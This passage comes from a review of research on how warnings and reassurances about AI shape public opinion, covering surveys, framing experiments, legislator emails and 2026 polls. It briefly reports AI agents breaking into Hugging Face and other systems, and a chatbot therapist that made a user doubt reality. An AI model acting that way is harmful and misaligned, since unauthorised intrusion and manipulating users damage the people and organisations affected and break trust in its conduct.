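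This method, maximum difference scaling, avoids the problem of people who rate everything highly. A message that people pick as the best and the worst equally often scores about zero. Averaged by theme, the order was:

1. Jobs
2. Children
3. Weapons of mass destruction
4. Inequality, mental health and existential risk, which people more often picked as least persuasive, with existential risk last

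Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that existential risk came last "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad sentence can pull down an average. A line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero.

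Everyone in the survey received a message, so it can only rank the messages against each other. Suppose 10% of people would sign a petition without seeing a message, 14% after an extinction message and 18% after a message about jobs. The extinction message works, but it ranks below jobs. If the figures were instead 10%, 8% and 10%, the extinction message would reduce signatures and the jobs message would have no effect, yet the ranking would be the same. A campaigner who can run only one advertisement therefore has a reason to choose jobs or children, but the survey can't show that extinction messages fail to mobilise anyone. It also relies on people's guesses about what would move them to act.

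Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low score partly by terror management theory, which holds that people defend their existing beliefs when reminded of death. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. In the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and by the Oxford student, participants mostly moved towards the warning, which does not fit well with a general refusal to listen, though the fear article's lower credibility suggests some resistance.

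Their other explanation, that people engage more with risks they can connect to their own lives, fits the ranking better. Weapons of mass destruction could also kill millions, and that theme came third. People have seen pictures of Hiroshima, whereas a machine takeover has no precedent. In the search data that Trippenbach and colleagues examined, interest in "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the warnings of 2023 and rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

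Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, and a third works for Blue State, a campaign agency. They have a professional interest in finding that the right message matters. They also want governments to prevent catastrophic risks, so they had no obvious motive to make the extinction theme look weak. They plan to use messages about everyday harms to win support for rules, such as safety testing and independent audits, that would also help against catastrophes. They acknowledge that governments might respond only with age limits on chatbots.

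People in the focus groups cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but they rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This is the efficacy problem again, since a worker who sees retraining as the remedy has little reason to write to a legislator.

### Making a distant risk feel close

If remoteness is the obstacle, a story about the reader's own life might help. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The As-If Machine*, using a program that helps people write such a story. Their two experiments covered cuts to science funding and a cyberattack on satellites, so the results apply to AI catastrophe only by analogy.

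A participant first answers questions about their circumstances. A language model then begins a story about an event in that person's life, such as a 14-month wait to see a specialist because of cuts to medical training. The participant continues the story for about six minutes, while the program offers optional phrases. Ashkinaze and colleagues randomly assigned other people to read an expert-written story on the same issue or to write an unrelated story with the program, such as one about meeting a celebrity.

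The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread.

| Effect of writing the personal story | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite security (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk feels, compared with the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk feels, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy, compared with the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
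| Support for the policy, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10, not significant | 0.67 |

Personal stories made both risks feel closer by nearly the same amount, but they changed policy views much more on satellites. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.54 means the average person who wrote a story supported satellite security more strongly than about 70% of those who read the expert's story. For science funding, the figure is 56%.

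Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect on satellites because the subject divides people less. They also replaced two questions on science funding with seven sliders on satellites, so better measurement may explain some of the difference. In both experiments, the estimated effects were larger among people who knew little about the issue.

The method may suit some AI risks better than others. A person can easily write about losing a job to a machine or spending a week without electricity after an AI-assisted attack, but extinction is harder to personalise because it leaves no daily life to describe. A story that makes an unlikely event feel close could also lead people to overestimate its probability, which is a drawback if the aim is to inform the public accurately as well as to raise concern.

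### Tests without a control group

Engagious, a message-testing firm, tested complete arguments for AI regulation, including a warning about catastrophe. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, held on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to record their reaction to each part of a script.

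The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

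The comparison can't show that the incident caused the improvement. Engagious had also replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that AI is dehumanising, and had added a remark acknowledging that the danger sounds like science fiction. AI was in the news in the weeks between the rounds, and focus groups are small enough for a few talkative people to change the mood. The firm doesn't report scores, the number of participants or the sponsor. To separate the causes, it would have had to randomly assign people to hear one version or the other in the same week.

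The tests are more useful for suggesting ideas to test properly. One such idea is that an actual incident persuades people who distrust the heads of AI companies. If so, an incident report written for security specialists may also make a public warning credible. Another finding from July is that participants supported six policies, including compulsory incident reports and an emergency off-switch, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation".

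*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the survey both before and after the event.

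The median probability the 89 respondents gave for extinction or similar disempowerment, if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median could only move in large jumps because people chose from seven ranges. Fifty-four respondents didn't change their answer. Of the 15 who knew a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

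The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, and many already put the risk at 50% or more. Some may have felt expected to give a higher answer, though the poll was anonymous. Soares also co-wrote the study of his own talk. Still, newcomers' views changed most both here and in the experiments on personal stories, so a warning may have the largest effect on people who have not heard it before.

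In a third test without a control group, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on severe dangers from AI. Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society much more negatively and were less confident that testing can make AI safe. Their answers on losing control of AI were inconclusive, and their views changed little on who is responsible for harm or whether AI will replace workers.

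The evidence for the first change is fairly strong because readers answered the same question twice. The drop in confidence in testing is less certain. Hou and colleagues measured it with one set of questions before the reading and another after, in the same order for everyone, so the second set may simply have led to more pessimistic answers. Their test of the Doomsday packet used only the people who read it, but they could check for this problem by comparing those readers with the 718 other participants, who answered the same questions but read neutral articles.

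If the drop is real, it is a problem for people who issue warnings to win support for compulsory evaluations. Fear-appeal theory implies that a reader who takes the threat seriously but doubts the remedy will do little. To address that doubt, a campaigner could accompany the warning with an example of a test that caught a dangerous fault.

### From belief to action

Together, the experiments suggest that warnings raise perceived risk fairly reliably, but that the increase need not produce a matching rise in support for a policy or willingness to act. The Engagious participants could back a rule without fearing a catastrophe, and people in Trippenbach's focus groups who worried about their jobs did not necessarily blame the government. Ashkinaze and colleagues made two risks feel equally close, but support for policies on each changed very differently.

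Health research also finds a gap between attitudes and intentions. The vaccination review cites a meta-analysis by Kim and Hunter that found a correlation of 0.64 between the two. Squaring that figure shows that differences in attitude account for about 41% of the variation in what people intend to do, which is a separate measure from what they actually do.

This also resolves most of the apparent conflict between the findings of Trippenbach and colleagues and those of the Oxford student. The student found that a frightening article increased support for a pause, compared with no article. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people thought messages about jobs and children were more likely to make them act. An organisation that wants people to take the danger seriously can use a message about catastrophe, but if it wants signatures, it should first test how many that message gets compared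 with one about jobs.

None of these researchers checked months later whether people who had read or heard a warning about AI still held the same views. An article's effect might fade within days, or a single warning might make people notice later ones. The effect of repeated exposure is just as uncertain. Hoes and Gilardi excluded anyone who had taken part in an earlier experiment, and Hou and colleagues say that longer exposure could still have effects. Hoes and Gilardi's control group had also lived through a year of headlines about extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines on a public that had already heard the warning, and can't show how much the first wave of warnings changed.

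Most of the experiments also leave out opponents' replies. Kestin raised objections at Harvard, but everyone in the hall heard them, so nobody can tell how the audience would have reacted to the talk alone. Engagious tested an optimistic script from opponents and found it weak, but did not measure whether it undid the effect of the warning. An experiment could measure this with four groups: one sees only the warning, one only the reply, one both and one neither. If researchers questioned all four again after three months, they would also learn which effects had lasted.

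## Experiments on reassuring messages, on who speaks, and on lawmakers

Companies and governments that want people to accept AI usually stress its benefits, such as faster medical scans or lower energy bills. Several survey experiments have tested such messages. Some also gave another group an unfavourable message, which allows a comparison.

### Good news and support for regulation

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a favourable text about AI, an unfavourable one, or nothing (the control group). The favourable text said AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The unfavourable text said that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Participants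 then answered questions on scales from −100 to 100. The table shows the difference between the average answer in each group that read a text and the average in the control group.

| Question | Favourable message | Unfavourable message |
|---|---|---|
| Should AI companies face stricter environmental regulation? | −4.2, not significant | +5.4 |
| Should the government subsidise AI-enabled heating and cooling? | +15.4 | −6.3 |
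| Would you prefer an AI-enabled thermostat to a traditional one? | +11.2 | +2.3, not significant |
| Will you use chatbots more in the next six months? | −0.6, not significant | −9.3 |

The claim in the paper's abstract that favourable messages lowered support for regulation is too strong. The p-value for that fall was 0.069, and Brodeur and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for a change only in the predicted direction. Ordinary two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values, to 0.14 for the favourable message and from 0.027 to about 0.054 for the unfavourable one, just above the usual threshold. People who read the favourable message still favoured stricter rules, averaging about 37 compared with about 42 in the control group.

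The favourable message had a much larger effect on subsidies, probably because it was about saving energy in buildings and the subsidy question was about heating and cooling them. The unfavourable message was about AI in general and mentioned ChatGPT, which may explain why it reduced people's intention to use chatbots but had no clear effect on their choice of thermostat. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the two messages differed in subject as well as in tone.

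A research team funded by Georgia State University avoided most of this problem. In May 2024 it gave Americans one of two mock news articles, each just over 400 words long. Both covered jobs, health care, public safety and education, but the first described the benefits of AI and the second described the risks. On education, for example, the first said AI would give pupils personal tuition, and the second said pupils might never learn to write. A control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

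The team had predicted that the article on benefits would make people think federal regulation was less important, but it didn't. The article on risks raised how important people rated regulation by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. In both experiments, good news about AI did little to reduce demand for regulation. People can expect a technology to be useful and still want the government to supervise it, as they do with medicines.

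### Trust after an article and after a conversation

Trust in AI itself may respond differently. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany. In the first, 862 people read an article about a study in which a chatbot had answered patients' questions better than doctors had. The progress version of the article stressed how useful this could be, while the risk version stressed uncertainty, possible harm and who would be accountable. The researchers also varied whether the article described the chatbot as warm and human-like, as precise and machine-like, or in plain terms.

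They report that the progress version raised trust by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. However, their statistical model allows the effect to differ between descriptions, and 0.43 is the effect for the plain one. Adding up the model's estimates gives the average trust for each version, relative to people who read the risk article with the plain description:

| Description of the chatbot | Risk article | Progress article | Difference |
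|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | +0.43 | 0.43 |
| Human-like | +0.28 | +0.31 | 0.03 |
| Machine-like | +0.48 | +0.43 | −0.05 |

The progress frame therefore made almost no difference when the article described the chatbot as warm or precise. Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that such descriptions reassure people who have just read about risks but are redundant for people who have read about progress. Calling the chatbot precise and objective in a worrying article raised trust about as much as rewriting the whole article to be optimistic.

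In the second experiment, 868 people read an optimistic or a worrying article about AI and labour shortages, then talked to a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces. The optimistic article had no significant direct effect on their trust in the chatbot. It made people less afraid, and less fearful people trusted the chatbot more, but this indirect effect was only about 0.05 points. People felt more personally connected to a chatbot called Kai, which had a human picture and a friendly manner, than to one called InfoBot, but they did not trust Kai more.

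Silva Luna and colleagues conclude that people judge AI differently when they talk to it. They may be right, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. In the second, the article and the conversation were about different subjects, so people had less reason to apply what they had read to the chatbot. The chatbots also had either a human-like or a machine-like personality, and the frame had made no difference in the first experiment either when the AI was described in those ways. Neither experiment included a group that read a neutral article, so the 0.43-point difference could have come from optimism raising trust, worry lowering it, or both.

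Even favourable AI news may start at a disadvantage. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, had 1,491 Americans read three short news items, on language, medicine and dating. Half read about advances in AI, and the other half about scientific findings that didn't involve AI. People trusted the AI items less in all three fields:

| Field | AI item | Item without AI | Gap in trust, in standard deviations |
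|---|---|---|---|
| Language | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | How babies learn language through rhythm | 0.75 |
| Medicine | Detecting cervical cancer from images | A treatment for ovarian cancer using mRNA | 0.23 |
| Dating | Romantic relationships with chatbots such as Replika | The brain chemistry of romantic love | 1.22 |

The medical comparison is the fairest because both items describe a way to deal with cancer. In the other two fields, participants compared a product with a discovery about human beings, and many people would distrust an artificial girlfriend for reasons that have little to do with their view of AI research. The gap of 0.23 is therefore probably the best of the three estimates of how much less people trust an advance because it involves AI. Every participant read some news, so the experiment can't show whether reading about AI raised or lowered trust.

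Warnings about AI may also affect trust in science more widely. In the Georgia State experiment, people who read about risks agreed more strongly that science replaces old problems with new ones, by 0.22 points on a seven-point scale. They also agreed more strongly that scientists should understand every possible problem before releasing more AI applications. The article on benefits changed neither answer. The question about science is an imperfect measure of trust because someone can believe that new technology creates problems and still trust scientists to report them honestly.

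### Telling people that scientists agree

Another way to reassure people is to tell them that experts agree. According to the gateway belief model, the idea behind such messages, people who learn of a scientific consensus first correct their estimate of how many scientists agree, then change their own beliefs, and finally their views on policy.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) applies the model to AI in two experiments. Messages about a consensus made people think more scientists agreed. That perception was linked to more favourable beliefs and more hope, which were linked to more support for AI research and more willingness to tell others about it. Beliefs mattered more than hope among participants who gave scientists a low rating for their ability to work together, while hope mattered more among those who gave them a high rating.

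The evidence is strongest for the first link, the message's effect on perceived consensus. The later links have the same weakness as the Oxford student's explanations, because the researchers randomised the messages but not people's beliefs or hopes.

Research on other subjects suggests that messages about scientific consensus change people's estimate of scientific agreement much more than their own beliefs or their support for action. A meta-analysis of 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination found that a single consensus message changed people's estimate of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations but their own belief in the facts by only 0.12. In a later experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries, a standard message about the consensus on climate change corrected many misperceptions but did not directly increase support for public action.

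There is also less consensus to report about AI than about climate change. Climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, whereas AI researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction vary enormously. A message could accurately say that about 70% of the AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed want safety research to have more priority. No published experiment appears to have tested whether that message would increase support for funding safety research.

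### Who gives the warning

The 2023 extinction statement relied almost entirely on its signatories, so it matters whether a warning persuades more people when it comes from a company head, a professor, a government or an employee who has resigned. When an executive criticises his own product, readers may believe him because he seems to have something to lose, or they may agree with the former technology executive Steve Dowling, who called such talk "part fundraising" in Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026).

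To settle this, researchers would have to show each group the same words, attributed to a different speaker. Brodeur and colleagues came close by citing a scientific study in half of their messages and a news article in the other half, with nearly identical wording otherwise. The source made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes, the preference for an AI-enabled fridge, and a single result could easily be due to chance. But both versions reported research findings, and neither named a speaker with an obvious interest in the answer. A journalist and a scientist describing the same electricity figures are much more alike than Sam Altman and someone who has just left OpenAI in protest.

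*Data for*, a dataset published by Zhang (2026), describes a more ambitious experiment. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults received information about AI's risks from one of six sources: AI, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media or well-known science commentators. The experiment measured their trust in AI and in science before and afterwards, along with their fear and how credible they found the information. The dataset contains the raw answers without analysis. With about 106 people for each source, the experiment could detect large differences between sources but would probably miss small ones. Answers from China may also be weak evidence of how Americans would react to a government or a company.

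The focus groups in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) don't isolate the effect of the speaker, because the firm dropped the executives' warnings when it added the Hugging Face break-in. A fair test would give two groups the same account of the break-in, attributed to an executive for one group and to an independent investigator for the other.

An experiment on chatbots offers indirect evidence that a speaker's reputation matters. In December 2025 and January 2026, researchers gave 2,144 Americans different messages before a short conversation with ChatGPT, some of which said that language models might be biased. The most effective one made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive than in the control group (confidence interval 16% to 40%). If people react to human speakers in the same way, critics could weaken a company head's warning by accusing them of self-interest, without answering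 the argument. However, a chatbot is an unusual speaker, and no one has shown that the figure applies to people.

No published experiment seems to have tested a warning from a departing employee. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted a lot of attention, but that doesn't show whether people believed him because he had left, because he had worked there or because they already agreed.

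### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

The experiments so far measured what members of the public say in surveys. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, measured what American state legislators did when they received an email about AI policy. Late in 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out, they and an AI think tank emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators to invite them to a webinar on AI that December.

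The researchers randomly assigned each legislator one of six emails, which combined three kinds of content with two frames. The content was a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, for the control group, background on the think tank and a link to its website. The frame stressed either economic and international competition or ethical and social effects. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked a link to further material, or registered for or attended the webinar.

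Compared with the control email, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%. These are relative increases, so they don't show how many legislators responded. If each kind of email went to 2,400 offices and 5% of the control group engaged, 120 control offices would have engaged, compared with 154 that received expert information and 161 that received a story. On these invented figures, the gap between stories and expert information would be only seven offices, and Schiff and Schiff reasonably treat the two as equally effective.

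The choice of frame made no clear difference either. Legislators were as interested in ethical problems as in economic competition, regardless of party. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, add that legislators in states without any AI legislation were more likely to respond, as were those in legislatures with more staff and resources. They call the second finding a dilemma because the legislatures with the least access to information arguably need it most.

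This is stronger evidence than a survey in one respect, because it recorded what legislators did when they didn't know they were being compared. But a click is weak evidence of how a legislator would vote, and an assistant may have been the one who clicked. The control email also gave people little reason to click, so the increases partly reflect the difference between an email about AI and one about a think tank.

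None of the stories warned of human extinction, and such a warning might interest legislators less than the story of a wrongful arrest did. Party loyalties may also matter more now. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, examines how state AI policy became partisan after at first appearing bipartisan. A new experiment could add one email about catastrophe and another about a real incident, such as the Hugging Face break-in, then compare later bills and votes as well as clicks.

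### Whether reassurance moves opinion as much as alarm

Brodeur and colleagues, the Georgia State team and at least two other teams have tested both kinds of message against a control group.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* describes an older American experiment with much shorter messages. Some participants read a sentence saying that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, while others read that it could "spell the end of humanity". In the other experiment, 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain watched a video about AI's effect on productivity, about AI replacing workers, or about something unrelated.

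| Experiment | Question | Effect of favourable message | Effect of unfavourable message |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* | Share who support developing AI | +1 percentage point | −3 percentage points |
| Georgia State | Effect of AI on jobs, health, safety, education and quality of life (1 to 7) | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Effect of AI on the environment (−100 to 100) | +20.5 | −29.4 |
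| Brodeur and colleagues | Effect of AI on humanity (−100 to 100) | +1.8, not significant | −10.5 |
| Managers | Plans to adopt AI and promote it at work | No significant effect on average | −0.4 to −0.5 standard deviations |

The unfavourable message had the larger effect in every row. The clearest exception among these experiments is support for subsidies. The good news about energy raised it more than twice as much as the bad news lowered it. The subsidy was for the technology that the good news had just praised, so reassurance may work best when it promises a specific benefit and people are then asked about that benefit.

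Each comparison has weaknesses. The Georgia State team removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to skip. The final sample had 1,330 people in the control group, 829 in the benefits group and 877 in the risks group. If the groups started out equal in size, more than a third of the people assigned to an article are missing from the results. If those people were a little over half a point more favourable to AI than the ones who stayed, the remaining readers started about 0.2 points more negative than the control group, and the true effects would be about +0.6 and −0.6. That is a large difference to assume, but the published results can't rule it out.

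These researchers also didn't establish that the two messages were equally strong. A claim that people will lose their jobs to AI may be more serious than a claim that AI will make offices more productive. The asymmetry is still fairly credible because it appears with single sentences, full articles and videos, and among managers as well as the general public, but its size is much less certain.

These favourable messages all described benefits. A company accused of endangering humanity would more likely reply that it has the danger under control. The closest test of that reply is the Oxford student's hopeful article, which described progress in reducing the risks. It raised support for a federal regulator, but it also acknowledged that AI could cause a catastrophe, which a company might well deny.

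## Opinion polls before and after the warnings of 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then argued for slower frontier development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for stronger safeguards. Most Americans heard about these events, so this time there was no control group. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 Americans, completed on 20 September, in which 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

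September is therefore a good test of whether warnings change opinion outside experiments. A fair test needs a question that a pollster asked in the same words before and after the warnings, but few of the figures that newspapers quoted that month have an earlier result to compare with.

### Three questions asked twice

Since March, Reuters/Ipsos had been asking Americans what effect AI was having on society. The share who said it was negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest so far. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points, which means that about 95% of such polls would come within 3 points of the true figure. A change between two polls is less certain than either poll, because luck affects both. If the August poll had the same margin, then:

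margin of error of the change = √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

The true change could therefore be anywhere from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. September's being the highest month is also weak evidence of a rise, because one month would be the highest even if the results varied only by chance.

The rise may still be real. In most of the experiments, a warning moved answers only modestly, and polls of this size often miss modest effects. If opinion had truly risen by 3 points, two such polls would detect the change about 30% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, a pollster would need at least 4,000 people in each poll.

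Quinnipiac University asked in March and September whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. In March, 55% expected more harm, according to Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026). In September, 53% did, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The share expecting more good was 34% both times.

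Another Reuters/Ipsos question is the closest to the claims in the warnings. In October 2026, 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and endanger humankind, about the same share as in August 2025.

| Question | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI has a negative effect on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | +3, give or take 4 |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | −2, give or take about 4 |
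| Reuters/Ipsos: AI could get out of control and endanger humankind | About the same (August 2025) | 62% of voters (October 2026) | Close to none |

These results rule out a large swing in opinion on these questions, but not a small one.

YouGov reported more movement. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings. YouGov draws its samples from people who have signed up to answer surveys. They may differ from everyone else, but if they differ in the same way each time, the polls can still measure change. Both sets of results could be right, because someone who went from fairly worried to very worried might have called AI's effect on society negative both times. The British rise could also have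 begun well before the week of warnings.

### How wording changes the result

Comparing different questions can produce a much larger change that never happened. Three American polls asked about the worst outcome within a few weeks of one another:

| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |
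| Reuters/Ipsos, October | AI could get out of control and endanger humankind | 62% of voters |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% |

ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) polled 2,545 adults on 9–13 October, with a margin of error of 2 points. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the results. The 33% who called the risk of extinction high can't be compared directly with Quinnipiac's 73% from a month earlier, because the 73% includes people who were only somewhat concerned about something that could potentially happen. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were very concerned, which is close to the October figure. Roser goes too far in concluding from the 73% that most Americans believe there is a risk to human survival, because people can be concerned about something they think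 is very unlikely.

The questions about speed also differ. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or didn't answer. Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies should do, and 77% chose either to slow down (47%) or to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety (30%). The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about the present pace on 24–28 September, and 64% said AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Across these polls, more people want AI to slow down than to speed up, but the results can't show whether that preference grew in September.

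Roser compared five American surveys from 2026 and found more negative than positive views of AI in each, however the questions were worded. He used only surveys that choose people at random, for example by telephone number or postal address, and excluded opt-in surveys, which anyone can join. To show how opt-in surveys can mislead, he cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

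Russians expressed similar worries when Naked Science and Russian Field polled 1,800 adults online on 3–6 November about fears that AI could escape human control. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that over 60% called these fears justified, but the figures it gives, 18% "definitely" and 41% "rather", add up to 59%. Older Russians were more worried, with 68% of those over 60 calling the fears justified compared with 49% of those under 30, whereas in the October ABC poll young Americans were the most negative about AI. The Russian poll was conducted only once, so it can't show whether the American warnings affected opinion there.

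### What else was in the news

Even a clear rise in September would be hard to attribute to the warnings. The summer's break-ins by AI agents were still in the news, and candidates in the November elections were arguing about data centres. About two-thirds of Americans in the October ABC poll opposed building new ones. Worry about jobs had been growing for longer. According to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) found that people leaned towards the same view in 34 of 37 countries, most of which had not had an election campaign about AI like the American one.

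The risks that people rated highest in October also suggest several causes. Respondents to the ABC poll said whether each of these was a high risk:

| Risk from the growth of AI | Share calling it high |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People can no longer make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humans become extinct | 33% |

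Respondents worried most about hacking, the subject of the summer's incidents, and least about extinction, the subject of Coxon's warning. Trippenbach and colleagues had also found that messages about jobs did better than messages about extinction. But this ranking doesn't show what caused the worry. People may have feared hackers just as much in 2025. Those who issued warnings in September could also cite the break-ins as evidence, so many people would have heard about the warnings and the break-ins together.

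News of the first break-in came out in July, before the August poll, so the 36% who were negative in August may already have included people it had alarmed. If so, the three-point rise would leave out much of the incident's effect.

A survey that was already under way on 8 September would be a better test. Researchers could compare people who answered in the three days before Coxon's resignation with similar people who answered in the three days after. Slow trends, such as worry about jobs, would hardly change in a week. Other news from those days could still affect the answers, but there would be much less of it than in the six months between Quinnipiac's polls.

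### Which rules people want

Support for regulation was already high well before the summer's incidents. An article in Social Europe (2026) describes a survey of 24,493 people in 11 wealthy countries, designed by researchers in Italy, Denmark, Britain and South Korea. The article dates the survey to spring 2024 in its summary and to 2024–2025 in its text. In every country, a majority wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Support ranged from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain.

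In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. The two questions are too different to compare, but the earlier survey shows that a large majority for independent oversight doesn't prove that the warnings worked. When four in five people already favour a policy, a warning can't add many supporters. It might make existing supporters care more, perhaps enough to change their vote, but these questions don't measure that.

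Nearly everyone supports safety when it appears to involve no trade-off, so questions that mention one are more informative. Quinnipiac's question mentioned slower development. Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose between safe, responsible development and staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 73% chose safety while 23% chose staying ahead. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said this about protecting workers. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about half considered promoting innovation that important, and slightly fewer considered competing with China that important.

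The 11-country survey also asked how strictly governments should regulate AI that replaces workers, and it varied who would gain:

1. Support for strict rules was highest when people lost their jobs and the company made no extra profit.
2. It was lower when the company's profits rose.
3. It was lowest when the technology also created new jobs.

People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right. New jobs made every group more tolerant, and the average preference fell below moderate regulation in all groups except the left, which came close. Many people therefore seem to judge AI at work partly by how it distributes gains and losses. A law that only requires tests for catastrophic abilities would not address that concern. The researchers suggest that generous unemployment insurance may explain why Danes and Norwegians accept looser rules. However, South Koreans accept them too,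 and 11 countries are too few to test the idea properly.

Americans who want rules for AI don't necessarily trust anyone to make them. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said neither party could do a good job of handling AI, while 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Pew had found in February 2026 that Democrats had become less confident than Republicans that Washington could regulate AI well (*In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026). A person can want a regulator but expect the current government to run it badly, which fear-appeal theory treats as a problem of efficacy.

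### Trust in AI scientists and companies

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked a random sample of Americans to rate AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general on credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to people. Respondents rated AI scientists lowest, mainly because they doubted their prudence and thought their work was causing unintended consequences. The study appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2025, and the center summarized it in *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*.

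Ratings of AI scientists did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, although far more people were using AI in 2025. That counts against the idea that people distrust AI scientists only because the field is new. The doubts also came before the warnings of 2026.

A University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 Americans in October 2025 found a similar worry. In it, 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% expected valuable ones, so many evidently expected both (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*). Most respondents (61.2%) also supported AI research, including many who expected harm.

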